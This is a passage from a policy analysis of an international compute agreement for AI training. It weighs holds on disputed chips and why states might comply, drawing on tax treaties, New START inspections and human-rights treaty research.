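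A compute agreement could put a similar hold on disputed chips. They could keep running existing models, but nobody could start a large training run on them until a state had counted them. If allowing a forbidden run were nine times as harmful as delaying a lawful one, the hold would be worth imposing whenever the chance that the run was forbidden exceeded 10 per cent. Governments would disagree about the ratio, but they should not treat the two mistakes as equally harmful in an agreement that exists because some training runs are dangerous.

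The hold could delay U's developer by months because of a dispute between two governments, and a rival could encourage a complaint to cause that delay. The technical body should lift the hold quickly if the complaint has no basis, or if H or O sets aside enough room for the chips while the case continues. Inspectors would also need evidence of whether the chips were training a model, which is the kind of information an army or a company most wants to protect. If H refused to provide it, switching the chips off would be the only reliable hold.

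### Whether states comply because they must deal again

A tax authority that ignores a settlement will soon suffer for it, because the other authority is handling many of its other cases and can respond in kind. The sum at stake in any one case is also small next to either state's budget. A compute agreement could produce similar repeated dealings, since O's companies may have data centres in a dozen countries and H will want more investment from O in later years.

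How much this restrains a state depends on what it could gain by cheating and how long it expects the relationship to last. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 to H each year, and H values each year at 90 per cent of the year before it. All future cooperation is then worth 9, so H will not cheat for a one-time gain of less than 9. If H also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance each year that the agreement will collapse, future cooperation is worth only about 1.7. In tax, a state rarely gains more than that by refusing a single refund. A government that expected a decisive lead from one large training run might cheat in either case.

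New START shows how quickly regular meetings and inspections can stop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that the treaty's commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. In 2020 it did not meet because of the pandemic, and each side carried out only two of its 18 permitted inspections, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia stopped inspections in 2022, as relations collapsed over its invasion of Ukraine, and suspended the treaty in 2023.

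The United States nonetheless judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit on deployed warheads in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. That may support the tax model, since Russia seems to have kept to the limit after it stopped cooperating. But Russia may have had no use for more deployed warheads, and without inspections or data the United States could not verify its estimate. A government that always wants more computing power would probably be less likely to keep to a limit.

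Politics also hampered the earlier commission. The thesis *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the first Reagan administration played down the Standing Consultative Commission between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating left less room for useful talks there. The commission still existed under the same rules, but one of the governments had become less willing to use it.

Research on human rights treaties suggests other reasons to comply. Di Filippo and colleagues report that states often respond more to pressure from powerful countries, such as conditions on aid, than to the prospect of equal treatment in return. They also cite findings that states complied with 19 to 39 per cent of adverse decisions by UN treaty bodies, and that failures often came from weak administration. Help with inspections and record-keeping might therefore improve compliance by a willing but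 understaffed H more than a threat would.

Pressure could work on H as well, because chips wear out and become outdated, and only a few companies make the best ones. If H ignored a settlement, the other members could stop selling it new chips, and within a few years its cluster would matter much less. Tax authorities have nothing comparable to withhold. But a government whose own companies make the chips would have much less to fear, and the other members would have to decide how much pressure they were willing to put on it.
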